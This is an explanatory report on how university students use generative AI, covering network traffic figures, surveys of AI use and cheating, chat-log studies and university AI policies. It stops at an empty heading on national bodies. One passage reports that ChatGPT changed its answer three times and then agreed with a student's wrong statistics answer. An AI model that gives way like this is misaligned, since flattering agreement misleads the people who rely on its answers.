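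OpenRouter, a service that gives its 2.5 million users access to many companies' models, measures use in tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long. Futurism reports that traffic to OpenAI's models on OpenRouter averaged 79.6 billion tokens a day in May 2025 and 36.7 billion in June, and attributes the drop to the end of the school year. According to TechRadar, traffic was back up to 78.3 billion tokens on 18 September.

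These numbers are weak evidence about university students. OpenRouter's customers are largely software developers who connect their own programs to a model, and one popular program can move billions of tokens by switching from OpenAI to a competitor. The dates also fit poorly. The peak came on 27 May, which Futurism describes as right in finals season, but the New York University students had sat their last exam on 14 May, and many American universities finish at about the same time. School pupils fit the late-May peak better, if students caused it at all.

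### Which chatbot?

ChatGPT was by far the most contacted of the dedicated tools in the New York University data. The 15 devices in the table had 40,153 contacts with ChatGPT, compared with 8,602 with Copilot, 1,005 with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, 510 with Claude and 61 with the AI search engine Perplexity. Surveys have found a similar pattern. In California State University's autumn 2025 survey, 84% of the students who responded said they used ChatGPT.

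The ranking of tools below ChatGPT is much less certain. More than half of the Copilot contacts came from one device, whose owner hardly used ChatGPT. Copilot appears on all 15 devices and ChatGPT on 14, even though Copilot had only about a fifth as many contacts. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and its web browser, so some of those contacts may have happened without anyone asking it a question. Deliberate use of Gemini can't be identified from the data.

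Kitsul reports that by 2026 Claude had risen from 73rd to 20th place in nine months among services on Princeton's network, ranked by outbound traffic volume. Some students no doubt switched to Claude, but a ranking by volume doesn't show how many people used it.

Outbound traffic presumably consists of the prompts, documents, images and code that people on campus send to the service, which vary widely in size. Koneva and colleagues measured an average of about 7.6 kilobytes for a text question and its answer. At that size, a student who asks 20 questions a day produces under five megabytes in a month. A researcher who uploads one 50-megabyte file of scanned documents sends more than ten such students produce in that month. Coding agents increase the differences between users because they often send large amounts of code with their prompts.

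Ericsson (2025) estimates that Invideo AI, a video-making app with relatively few users, consumes 504 megabytes of mobile data per user each month, the most of any AI app it examined. A campus ranking by traffic volume could place such an app above a chatbot that far more students use.

A service's rank also depends on how much traffic the services around it carry, so Claude's climb doesn't show how much its own traffic grew. Modest growth could have been enough if many services in the middle of the list carried similar amounts of traffic, but larger gaps between them would have required much more growth. Princeton's network carries the traffic of laboratories, administrators and professors as well as students, so a few research groups that adopted Claude for programming might account for much of the climb.

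Claude's traffic was also growing rapidly outside universities. An analysis by Kentik, which sells network-monitoring software, found that between late January and late April 2026, Claude's flows per second roughly tripled and overtook Gemini's, while ChatGPT's more than doubled. Princeton's figures may therefore reflect a general shift in how people use AI, particularly for programming, more than anything specific to its students. Weekly counts of the distinct student accounts contacting each service would settle the matter, but no university appears to have published them.

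## How many students use AI, and how much of that use is cheating?

Surveys are still the best way to find out how many students use AI when there are no counts of the student accounts that contact each chatbot. They also cover off-campus use and can include questions about what students used AI for. But students interpret questions differently and may not want to admit to cheating, so surveys measure AI use much better than they measure misconduct.

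### Almost every British undergraduate

In December 2025, the polling company Savanta surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report that 95% had used AI that academic year, compared with 92% in the 2025 survey and 66% in 2024. They weighted the answers by characteristics such as gender, year of study and type of university, and give a margin of error of about three percentage points. Kortext, which makes AI study software, has sponsored all three surveys.

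The 95% covers AI used for any purpose, including hobbies and paid work. Students could also count Google Translate, Grammarly and automatic captions on YouTube, and few students go a year without using any of these. A second question is more useful here because it covered only generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, and only its use in preparing assessed work. Even so, 94% had used generative AI for this in at least one way, up from 89% in 2025 and 53% in 2024.

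The students also said which of these uses they would typically consider acceptable.

| Use of generative AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Searching the internet | 36% | 39% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
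| Generating text, then editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
| Making visual aids, audio or other media | 13% | 18% |
| Including AI-generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

The use in the last row looks most like cheating, and the share of students reporting it rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026, too large a change to be chance in a sample of this size. But HEPI asked whether students had *ever* done these things. A final-year student in the first survey had had ChatGPT for about a year, while one in the latest survey had had it for her whole degree. Some of the rise would therefore have happened even if students were no more likely to use AI this way in any given year.

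The 12% figure is not a misconduct rate either, because many students now take assessments that encourage or require AI, as Stephenson and Armstrong point out. More students consider it acceptable to include AI text directly than have done it, and some of those who consider it acceptable may be right about their own courses.

Small differences in wording also affect the results. Only 56% of students said they had used AI that year for "generating text", down from 64% in 2025, yet 61% had at some point asked it to explain concepts for assessed work, which also involves generating text. Some students probably took "generating text" to mean text to hand in. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest instead that students are moving to more specialised tools, though they say the reason for the drop is unclear.

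Nearly everyone has now tried AI, so how often students use it is more informative than whether they do. In a survey by American University's Kogod School of Business, more than 80% of college students had used AI for academic work in the past six months, and nearly a third were using it 11 or more times a week, according to Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026). Most Brown University undergraduates use generative AI weekly or daily, according to a provost-led report described in The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*.

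### Middlebury and the trouble with "automation"

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, emailed a survey to all 2,760 students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the 739 who started the survey, 634 reached the questions on AI, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the college's mix of majors.

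They found that 82.5% of students used generative AI for academic work, but many of them didn't use it much. Of all students, 23.5% used it a few times a semester, 22.2% a few times a month, 26.2% a few times a week, and 10.6% daily or almost daily.

Only about a quarter of students responded, and keen AI users may have been more willing to answer a survey about AI. The student newspaper's own survey that spring reached 37% of students and found that 85.2% of respondents used AI in their classes. The two results agree, which is reassuring, but both surveys were voluntary and could easily have attracted the same sort of people.

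AI use varies most by field of study. Contractor and Reyes found that 87.4% of natural science students and 84.5% of social science students used AI, compared with 59.5% in languages and 53.8% in literature. Students with below-median grades were more likely to use it than those above the median (87.1% against 80.3%). Weaker students may look for more help, or heavy use may have already hurt their grades. The second explanation seems less likely because the grades came from students' first year, when many had not yet started using AI.

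Contractor and Reyes also tried to measure how much students use AI for augmentation, where it mostly works with the student, and for automation, where it mostly does the work for her. They asked AI users about ten academic tasks, and a separate online panel of 56 undergraduates and 51 college instructors judged which category each task belonged to. On average, 56.0% of AI users had used it for each augmentation task and 45.4% for each automation task.

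The two figures are averages across tasks, so they don't mean that 45.4% of student AI use is automation. The rates for individual tasks also suggest that the automation group is an odd mixture. Explaining concepts (80.3% of AI users), generating ideas (61.9%), editing drafts (47.3%) and help with code (34.4%) average 56.0%, so these four were very probably the augmentation tasks. That would leave summarising (74.0%), finding information (63.1%) and proofreading (54.1%) under automation, along with writing essays (23.5%). Contractor and Reyes did put summarising and proofreading under automation when they reanalysed a survey from many countries.

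If so, having a chatbot check a student's spelling counts as automation, and having it write most of her program counts as augmentation. The panel judged tasks, but the same task can be either one, depending on what the student asks for.

The essay figure is more relevant to misconduct than either average. Since 82.5% of students used AI, the 23.5% of users who reported asking it for an essay are about 19% of all students. Some may only have wanted to see what an essay might look like, while other students who submitted an AI-written essay may have chosen not to report it.

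### What students type

Chat logs show what students ask AI to do. For *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (2025), Ammari, Chen and colleagues at Rutgers paid 36 undergraduates at an American public university $10 each for their entire ChatGPT history. The histories contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024.

Account histories include off-campus use, so unlike campus traffic, they can show whether students use ChatGPT less during breaks. These students used it less over spring break, during the summer and around the December holidays, as one would expect if coursework drove much of their use. They averaged 45 sessions each, with a standard deviation of 66, which means that a few heavy users accounted for a good part of the total.

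Much of what the students typed had nothing to do with their courses. They asked for help with CVs, cover letters and emails, and one discussed mixed feelings about seeing a therapist. The logs also show what happened when ChatGPT got something wrong, which a tick-box survey would miss. One student insisted on a wrong answer to a statistics question until ChatGPT, after changing its answer three times, agreed.

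Many more students took part in a study at the Technion in Israel, where 821 undergraduates in six courses submitted 2,078 chat logs from their assignments in exchange for up to 2% of the course grade. Karidi, Amir and Roll (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, had a language model label each of the 15,887 student messages by what the student wanted, such as an explanation, a solution or a check, and by what the request was about.

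About half of the turns concerned the assignment or its subject matter, roughly 30% concerned something the AI had said earlier, and about 20% concerned the student's own work. In most turns, students asked either for an explanation ("why does this formula work?") or for a result without one ("solve this integral"). In the three mathematics courses, students seldom showed the AI their own work. They did so more often in the courses with open-ended writing, where they also asked for more checking and rewriting.

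Karidi and colleagues interpret this to mean that students give AI a supporting role in structured problems. That is hard to accept as it stands, because one of the two main kinds of request in those courses is to solve the integral, and a student who asks for that may be handing over the whole problem. The interpretation therefore depends heavily on the balance between "explain" and "solve" requests. Karidi and colleagues also didn't check the model's labels against human ones, whereas Ammari and colleagues did and found substantial agreement.

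Survey and log percentages are not directly comparable, because surveys count people while most log studies count messages or conversations. Contractor and Reyes cite an Anthropic study in which 33.5% of conversations with Claude were requests for technical explanations or solutions for assignments. In the Middlebury survey, 80.3% of AI users had used it to explain concepts. Both figures can be true, because a student who asked for only one explanation would still count in the survey.

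Neither log study can show how common cheating is. Students who had broken the rules had a good reason not to volunteer, and participants at the Technion chose which chats to submit. The logs also don't include the final essay or the course's AI policy, so even a request for a complete essay doesn't prove misconduct.

### Who uses AI less

The largest survey of undergraduates' AI use covered more than 95,000 students at 20 research-intensive public universities in the United States in spring 2024. Igor Chirikov, Kizilcec and a third researcher published the results in *Science* in May 2026. According to Kapoor, about two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and almost 40% used it at least monthly. Low-income students, women and students from under-represented racial groups used it less.

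Other surveys also found higher use among men and students from higher-income households. In HEPI's survey, 59% of students from households with a main earner in professional, managerial or other non-manual work had used AI to generate text, against 51% of those whose main earner did manual work or was unemployed. For both writing code and analysing data, the figures were about 20% and 13%. At Middlebury, 88.7% of men and 78.4% of women used AI, and the difference stayed at about ten percentage points when Contractor and Reyes compared students with the same field, race, type of school and year.

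The evidence on race is less consistent. At Middlebury, Black students had the highest rate of AI use (92.3%) and Hispanic students the lowest (77.9%). But the sample included only about 23 Black students (3.6%), so two or three different answers would have moved their rate by around ten points. A survey of 95,000 students is a much better guide to a national pattern, although that pattern needn't hold at every college.

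Cost probably doesn't explain the whole income gap. ChatGPT has a free version, as Stephenson and Armstrong point out, and 88.0% of AI users at Middlebury relied on it. Only 11.4% paid for any AI service. The share was 29.7% in a similar survey at Harvard, which Contractor and Reyes cite. Chirikov worries that the gap will grow as the best models get more expensive and poorer students are left with weaker ones with tighter limits.

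Universities can reduce the difference by buying access for everyone. In HEPI's survey, 38% of students said their university provided AI tools, up from 9% in 2024. But a licence helps only students who know about it, and just 10.0% of Middlebury's students knew that the college gave them free access to Microsoft Copilot.

### Nine per cent of whom?

The best-known result of the *Science* paper is a 9% rate of cheating with AI. Kapoor, writing for Chirikov's own university, describes this as at least 9% of the students who used AI, rather than of all students. About two-thirds of students used AI, so the cheating rate for the whole student body is roughly 6%, or about 5,700 of the 95,000.

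The cheating rate was higher outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It varied even more with how often students used AI. Among daily users, 26% had cheated with it, compared with 7% of monthly users.

Chirikov interprets that last comparison cautiously. Frequent use may lead students to cheat, perhaps because they get used to asking for help and stop noticing when it becomes cheating. Students who are inclined to cheat may also use AI more. And cheating with AI counts as use, so a student who has a chatbot write every assignment will be a frequent user for that reason alone.

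Daily users also have more opportunities to cheat. They use AI about 30 times as often as someone who uses it once a month, but they were less than four times as likely to have cheated. Cheating could therefore make up a smaller share of a daily user's activity than of a monthly user's. The survey asked whether students had cheated, not how often.

### Asking without asking

Students have little reason to admit misconduct in a university survey. Chirikov told Kapoor that his team used an indirect method to make it easier for students to answer honestly, but he did not say which method. One common indirect method is the list experiment, in which respondents report how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones.

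Suppose researchers randomly split a large group of students in half. The first half see four harmless statements, such as "I have a part-time job" and "I have changed my major", and report only how many are true of them. The second half see the same four plus a fifth, "I have handed in AI-generated work as my own, knowing it might not be allowed". A student who answers "three" does not reveal which three statements are true.

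If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.09, the fifth statement must account for the difference:

2.09 − 2.00 = 0.09, or 9% of students.

Nobody can tell which students those are, but researchers can repeat the subtraction within a group, such as daily users or biology majors, and get a rate for that group.

This privacy makes the estimate much noisier. Most of the variation in the totals comes from the harmless statements, such as those about part-time jobs and changed majors, and the researchers are looking for a difference of only 0.09 between the two groups' average totals, on a scale from zero to five. If each harmless statement is true of half the students, independently of the others, the totals in the first group have a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the resulting 95% margins of error around an estimate of 9% with those for a direct question that everyone answers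 honestly.

| Students surveyed | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.8 points | ±12.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | ±4.0 points |
| 95,000 | ±0.2 points | ±1.3 points |

With 1,000 students, about as many as in HEPI's survey, a list experiment could not distinguish a cheating rate of 9% from one of zero or 20%. It would need about 50 times as many students to be as precise as the direct question. Researchers can improve the precision somewhat by choosing harmless statements that tend to cancel out, so that most people's totals are close to two. But estimates for smaller groups would still be imprecise. With 2,000 students in one major, the margin in this example would be about nine points either way, as large as the estimate.

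Other indirect methods have much the same drawback. In one of them, each student tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" if it lands tails. This protects students because a "yes" may be due only to the coin, but the random answers add noise to the results.

A list experiment works only if the fifth statement doesn't change how students answer the other four, and if they count honestly. The second condition fails most obviously when a student has cheated and all four harmless statements also apply to her, because answering "five" would reveal that she had cheated. In the invented example, all four harmless statements apply to one student in 16. If all the cheats among them said "four" instead, the estimate would drop from 9% to about 8.4%.

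Careless answers raise the estimate instead. A student who picks a number at random averages 2.0 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, because the second list is longer. If 5% of students did this, a true rate of 9% would come out at about 11%, and a survey of students who had never cheated would still produce an estimate of 2.5%. Indirect questions reduce the incentive to lie, but the resulting estimate is not necessarily a minimum.

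### Old data and a narrow question

Chirikov himself says the survey feels like it's "from a past life already". *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026), a Times Higher Education article by Arizona State University biologists Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell, calls the data obsolete for decisions about teaching or policy. ChatGPT gained the ability to handle images and audio in May 2024, partway through the data collection, and models that were much better at reasoning came out that September. By the end of the year, students could easily have AI do much of the coursework that it could not do in the spring.

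Chan and Brownell also object to the question, which by their account asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own work, knowing that it might not be allowed. An essay or a lab report would count, but they argue that a multiple-choice answer would not, and large biology courses rely heavily on questions with one correct answer. The paper puts cheating among biology students at only 5%. That could mean that biology students are more honest than business students, or that they write fewer essays.

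Some evidence supports the second reading. Ammari and colleagues found enough multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions in their students' ChatGPT histories to make them a separate category. The logs don't show whether each question came from a graded quiz or a practice test, but students were using ChatGPT for such questions in 2023.

The phrase about knowing that it might not be allowed could make the estimate too high or too low. A student who was unsure of the rule could truthfully say yes without having broken it. Chirikov gives a reason to think the figures are conservative, which is that students who were sure their use was fine would say no even if the syllabus banned it. In HEPI's survey, 15% of students considered it acceptable to put AI text directly into assessed work. An estimate like Chirikov's would not count any of them who did so on a course that forbids it.

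The current rate is probably higher than 9% of users, because the tools have improved, more students use them often, and the share of British students who have included AI text directly has quadrupled. We can't say how much higher until someone repeats the survey. The 2024 data would then be a useful baseline, which is a reason not to dismiss them as Chan and Brownell do.

### What universities can prove

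Disciplinary records give far lower numbers. In 2025, the Guardian used freedom-of-information requests to ask 155 UK universities about proven cases, and 131 replied. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) reports that the newspaper found nearly 7,000 confirmed cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Partial figures for 2024–25 pointed to about 7.5 per 1,000, according to The News International's *Thousands of UK students caught cheating using AI*.

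In Chirikov's survey, 6% of all students, or 60 per 1,000, had cheated with AI. That is nearly 12 times the 5.1 recorded cases per 1,000 students in the same academic year. The comparison is rough because the countries differ and the survey counted students who had ever cheated with AI, not just those who had done so that year. Still, a gap that large is not surprising, because a case is recorded only if a marker suspects cheating and reports it, and the university then finds enough evidence.

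Gaps in record-keeping make the counts even less reliable. Oneindia's *CheatGPT?* reports that over a quarter of the universities that replied did not record AI misuse as a separate category in 2023–24. The University of East Anglia's *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence* lists 1,473 confirmed cases of misconduct from 2019–20 to 2024–25 under a regulation that covers plagiarism, collusion and contract cheating together, and someone would have had to read every file to find out how many involved AI.

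A sharp rise in cases can therefore come from more cheating, greater suspicion among markers or a new category in university records. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) reported increases of up to fifteenfold in suspected cases at some members of the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive British universities. The article also describes record-keeping across universities as patchy.

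Oneindia gives 15.2 proven cases of traditional plagiarism per 1,000 students in 2023–24 and a projected 8.5 in 2024–25. If this projection and the one for AI cases were right, AI cases rose by 2.4 per 1,000 while plagiarism cases fell by 6.7, so the combined total dropped from 20.3 to 16.0. This is probably because many students who would once have copied now generate their text instead and are caught less often, though students may have become more honest. A university that looked only at its misconduct totals could conclude that cheating was declining.

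How universities establish guilt also affects the number of recorded cases. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities, found that they increasingly rely on students' declarations, vivas (oral examinations about the submitted work) and admissions of misconduct. Where a case depends on an admission, a student who cheated but denies it may not be counted.

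## What rules have universities set?

Whether a student's use of AI counts as cheating depends on the rules, which differ between universities and often between courses in the same department. For example, a student who has done the reading for an economics essay might want a chatbot to suggest an outline. Some universities would treat that as misconduct unless her lecturer had allowed it. Others would let her do it, possibly on an account the university pays for.

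### The bans of early 2023

The simplest rule is a general ban. Sciences Po, a leading French university, announced one in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and warned that offenders might face expulsion. The University of Hong Kong followed with its own ban in February. The Federal's *From Bengaluru to Paris, varsities, colleges mull banning ChatGPT* reported that several institutions in Bengaluru had restricted AI tools or were preparing to.

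Even these bans were closer to defaults that a lecturer could override than to total prohibitions. Sciences Po allowed supervised use for specific course purposes, and students in Hong Kong could use ChatGPT with their instructor's written permission. RV University in Bengaluru banned ChatGPT and announced surprise checks on suspicious work. But The Tatva's *Bengaluru colleges ban use of ChatGPT, the AI agent that writes assignments* reports that the university also told students it would explicitly permit AI for some work, to prepare them for workplaces that use it.

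The University of Hong Kong's ban lasted about half a year. In September 2023, the university began giving students free access to ChatGPT, limited to 20 prompts a month.

*Seeing ChatGPT Through Universities' Policies, Resources, and Guidelines* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2024) examined the official pages of 104 top-ranked US universities and found none that completely prohibited generative AI as of April 2024. Ten allowed it on conditions such as proper citation, 57 left the decision to instructors, and 37 had no clear position.

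Some restrictions have returned in 2026, especially in law schools. ABC7 Chicago's *University of Chicago bans use of phones laptops for law students* (2026) reports that first-year law students there may no longer use phones, tablets or laptops in class, a change meant to curb AI use. The rule wouldn't stop students from using a chatbot for an essay at home. The EDU Ledger's *School Districts and Universities Ban AI* (2026) describes educators, including some in law programmes, who are rewriting their integrity rules more to ensure that students still learn to think than to catch AI use.

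### Blocking the site

A university can also try to enforce a ban through its own network, by refusing to look up a chatbot's domain name or by dropping connections that contain it. RV University blocked ChatGPT during general tutorials and lab sessions, when a block is most likely to work because students are on campus and often using university computers.

The clearest current examples of network blocks are motivated by data security rather than cheating. UNSW, whose campus provided the earliest published measurements of AI traffic, blocks the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on its network and managed devices. UNSW's *Using ChatGPT Edu* attributes this to Australian government advice on data security. The University at Buffalo bars DeepSeek on its devices and networks for similar reasons, according to Zamer (2026) in *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban*. Students at either university can still use other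 chatbots for help with essays. Tulane's provost, Robin Forman, said that the university would not restrict ChatGPT on student Wi-Fi, according to Moran.

Students can get around a campus network block by using mobile data. When the University of Texas at Austin blocked TikTok on its network, one person told Government Technology that the app still worked if you turned on your data. A student who lived on campus said she used TikTok less because of the ban and disliked having to switch. That inconvenience may discourage casual use of TikTok, but it is unlikely to deter a student who hopes generative AI will save her a night's work on an essay. She may also be writing at home, off the university's network.

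A chatbot's provider can block it on every network. Gizmodo's *China Takes on Student Cheating by Shutting Off AI Nationwide During Exams* describes how several AI companies disabled the features that could answer questions from a photograph of a test paper during China's college entrance exam in June 2025. Switching to mobile data did not restore them. The shutdown also affected university students who were using the tools for coursework, and their complaints were largely what publicised it, according to Mothership (2025). A few days of disruption may be acceptable for one national exam, but universities set essays all year round, on dates that no provider could plan for.

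### Who decides, and what if nobody has?

American universities usually let instructors decide how AI may be used. In *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, LaFrance (2026) found that the country's flagship public universities typically left teaching decisions about AI to individual courses. If an instructor has written a rule, students can find it in the syllabus.

If an instructor hasn't set a rule on AI use, whether students may use it depends on the university's default. Of the 57 universities in Wang and colleagues' study that let instructors decide, 27 prohibited AI unless the instructor allowed it. Another 29 took no position, so at most one permitted AI by default.

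Instructors at the University of Michigan have been told that students may use AI to enhance their learning unless a course expressly prohibits it, according to Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). The committee contrasts this with Duke, where unauthorised use counts as cheating. Stanford forbids AI help with assignments unless the syllabus allows it, according to Piedmont Exedra's *It's complicated*. Brandeis University has the same rule, according to *As Brandeis clarifies its generative AI policies, some questions remain among students* (2026) in its student newspaper, The Justice.

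| University | If the course has no AI rule, may she ask for an outline? |
|---|---|
| Brandeis | No |
| Duke | No |
| Stanford | No |
| Michigan | Yes, if it helps her learn |
| Brown (proposed) | Probably not |
| British Columbia | Every syllabus must have a rule |

Leaving the choice to instructors also means that one student can face several rules in a week. DormWay, a company that collects syllabi, gives three examples from Michigan. A film and television course allows AI if it supports the learning outcomes and students reflect on how they used it, a political science course bans it, and a statistics course allows it for some coding but not for exam preparation or writing up case studies. DormWay found more than one approach at 141 of the 276 institutions for which it had at least three syllabi mentioning AI. It had only three such syllabi from some institutions, so it will have missed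 some where courses differ.

### Scales and disclosure

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024), a study of policies and guidelines at 116 US institutions, found that 56% gave instructors sample syllabus text, often with options such as "embrace", "limit" or "prohibit".

The AI Assessment Scale gives instructors a common set of graded labels for specifying which intellectual tasks students may use AI for. Brown's committee describes it as more nuanced than a choice between three options. One level allows AI for planning but not for writing. If the economics lecturer chose that level, the student could use AI for her outline but would have to write every paragraph without it.

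Some scales classify whole courses, and others classify individual assignments. In 2026–27, teaching staff at Centre College, a liberal arts college in Kentucky, are piloting a system that puts each course into one of four categories. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) describes a small private university that labels each assignment according to whether AI is prohibited, permitted or required. Labelling assignments takes more work, but it allows different rules within a course. A single label for the economics course would have to cover both the essay and a statistics exercise in which students might reasonably get AI help with code.

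Some instructors set limits by assignment without using a scale. Southeastern Oklahoma State University's *Syllabi Polices for Generative AI Policies* (2024) includes a sample policy from an introductory arts management course. Students may use AI only to write mission statements, a sample budget and plans for their own arts organisation, and they must document and cite that use.

Compulsory disclosure gives students more freedom than a list of permitted uses, as long as they declare how they used AI. One course policy in *Classroom Policies for AI Generative Tools* (Eaton, 2023) required students to mark which parts of their work AI had generated and capped these at 25% of the whole. Such a cap is hard to apply to an economics essay. An AI-generated outline might contribute none of the essay's words and still determine the order of its arguments, while a chatbot's comma corrections could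 affect most of the sentences without changing the economics.

For that reason, a description of what the student did is more useful to a marker than a percentage. The developers of the AI Assessment Scale recommend that students document their use rather than cite it, because nobody else can look up a chatbot's answer as they would a journal article. The economics student might write two sentences explaining that she asked for an outline, dropped one of its sections and wrote the text herself. This takes an honest student about a minute, but the lecturer has little way of knowing whether the explanation is complete.

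### What instructors write

The best evidence on course rules comes from *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (Chirikov, 2026), by one of the researchers behind the survey of 95,000 students. Chirikov used a language model to analyse 31,692 syllabi that a large public university in Texas had made available between 2021 and 2025. Doing this by hand would have taken about 3,000 hours. Texas law requires public universities to post their syllabi, so the collection should not favour instructors who like to discuss AI, as a voluntary survey might.

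Instructors set highly restrictive rules after ChatGPT's release and then relaxed them. The reasons they gave for mentioning AI also changed, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026). Academic integrity was the main concern in 63% of course materials in spring 2023 and in 49% by autumn 2025. Over the same period, calls for students to attribute their AI use rose from 1% to 29%, and references to AI as a learning tool grew from almost nothing to 11%. These are presumably shares of the syllabi that mention AI, not of all syllabi.

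Chirikov also looked at rules for particular tasks, and here the differences are large.

| Task | Policies mentioning the task that ban AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or revising | 79% |
| Reasoning and problem-solving | 65% |
| Coding and technical work | 20% |
| Editing or proofreading | 17% |

These figures don't mean that 79% of courses ban AI for drafting, because instructors who don't object to it may never mention drafting. Those who teach programming, meanwhile, may mention code specifically to allow AI. The percentages probably exaggerate how much the views of instructors as a whole differ from task to task, but a gap of 62 percentage points between the top and bottom rows is too big to dismiss.

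It also exposes a practical problem for students. Suppose the economics student asks a chatbot to "improve this paragraph" in her finished draft. Instructors usually allow proofreading, such as fixing her grammar, but ban revising, such as reorganising her argument. A chatbot will often do both at once, and she can't tell which she'll get until she reads the answer.

Restrictions on AI eased in every field except the arts and humanities. Students often take a literature or history course to learn how to draft, so a lecturer who bans AI for drafting may be asking the same question as a computing lecturer who allows it for routine code, namely whether AI would do the work students are there to learn. Another possible explanation is that humanities lecturers dislike the technology more.

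Instructors may have loosened their rules on AI because they have thought harder about it or because they have given up. Chirikov rejects the second explanation because many have added assignments that require AI, and a "not insignificant" number let students use it throughout the course, even in exams. This is good evidence about those instructors but weaker evidence about the rest, who may have loosened their rules because, as he suggests, outright bans are hard to enforce. If most of them had redesigned their teaching around AI, more than 11% would probably mention it as a tool for learning.

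The study covers one university, and others may well differ. Brown's committee used a language model to analyse almost 3,000 of the university's syllabi and found that only about a quarter had any AI policy in 2023–24 and a third in 2024–25. Among the syllabi with a policy, roughly equal shares banned AI and allowed some use in the first year, and slightly more allowed it in the second. This change is small but in the same direction as the Texas results.

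Two out of three Brown syllabi from 2024–25 didn't mention AI. In a feedback form a year later, in October 2025, more than three-quarters of the teaching staff who responded said they had a course policy on AI. The syllabi are a better guide to what students were given in 2024–25, because the form came later and only 105 staff responded, probably those with the strongest views on AI.

### Three universities in 2026

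Since 1 September 2026, the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada has required every syllabus to explain how students may or may not use generative AI in the work they submit. UBC Okanagan's *Syllabus statements on academic integrity and generative AI* describes the same requirement at the university's second campus and makes instructors responsible for meeting it. The University of Minnesota introduced a similar rule in July, according to its *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes*. Instructors at both universities still choose whether to allow AI, so courses at the same university can have opposite rules.

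UBC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Syllabus Language* advises instructors to specify what AI use each assignment allows, give their reasons, and explain how students should disclose any use. For example, an instructor might allow students to use AI to outline and proofread an essay but not in an exam. The guidance also suggests limiting the rules to assessed work, since many students already use chatbots to explain concepts or write practice questions.

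It is hard to ban AI from assignments without also banning its use for study. UBC Okanagan's *Course Syllabus to Include Gen AI Use Guidelines* offers instructors wording for a complete ban, which forbids students to use AI "to complete or support the completion of" any assignment. That wording would cover a student who asks a chatbot to explain a statistical method she needs to understand to finish her essay, although the university's general guidance treats this as ordinary study.

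In August 2026, Brandeis emailed students a revised code of conduct. Instructors are expected to state an AI policy for each course, and where they haven't, students may not use AI. The university gives instructors four sample statements, from most restrictive to most permissive. Some let students use AI to review course material or refine their writing, but none lets them submit AI-generated work as their own. The economics student would therefore need to find permission before asking AI for her outline, while at Michigan she would only need to check that nobody had prohibited it.

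At Brown, the committee recommended a university-wide baseline for AI use in July 2026, which departments, instructors and the rules for individual assignments could override. The baseline was modeled on what students may ask of other people. Students could have a chatbot quiz them on the material or point out confusing passages in a paper, because a classmate or roommate may do the same. They could not pay a service to solve a take-home exam problem, whether a person or a machine solves it.

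One of the committee's examples applies to the economics student. The committee considers it generally unacceptable for a professor at another university to provide "a custom outline for a required paper", and a chatbot's outline is much the same.

The comparison with human help is useful because students already know most of the rules. But those rules developed when help was scarce. A roommate might read one or two drafts, while a chatbot will comment on thirty. By the end, the student may have contributed very little to the argument, even though no single request broke the rule. The committee expects the community's view of the baseline to change over time, and it seems likely to change first on this kind of repeated feedback.

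Brown hasn't adopted the baseline yet. Its provost, Francis J. Doyle III, asked an expanded committee to write policy templates that staff could use from the autumn. He said a university-wide discussion would consider whether to have a common baseline. The committee wants to avoid highly specific rules that would soon be out of date, and to place less emphasis on punishment.

### When the university buys the chatbot

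A growing number of universities pay for AI while their instructors are still deciding whether to allow it. California State University announced in February 2025 that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to universities, to more than 460,000 students. The contract was worth about $17 million over 18 months, or roughly $2 per student per month. The University of Colorado announced a similar deal for its four campuses in February 2026. Farzan (2026) reports in *CSU went all-in on AI* that California's other large public system, the University of California, has neither a single AI product nor compulsory rules.

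Universities usually justify the expense by citing fairness and privacy. CU Boulder argues that everyone should be able to use advanced tools regardless of their department's resources, and that the university version is more secure than the public one. Brown's committee also cites fairness in arguing for buying more than the Google Gemini tools its students already have, because some students can afford premium subscriptions and others in the same class cannot.

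A student with a university ChatGPT account still needs permission to use it for an essay. At San Diego State University, part of the California State system, the teaching centre's *Add an AI Syllabus Statement* offers a sample statement that prohibits generative AI in a course except as the instructor approves, and treats any other use as a violation. A university can consistently provide a tool and restrict its use, as universities do when they provide calculators but ban them from some exams. But a student who logs in to ChatGPT through her university account could easily take the university's purchase as permission to use it.

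A university licence may not cover undergraduates. UNSW offers ChatGPT Edu to its staff and research students, with a monthly allowance of credits for the more demanding features. The university warns them that using AI in ways that breach assessment requirements may be misconduct, and tells them not to enter assessment answers into the tool.

### What national bodies have done

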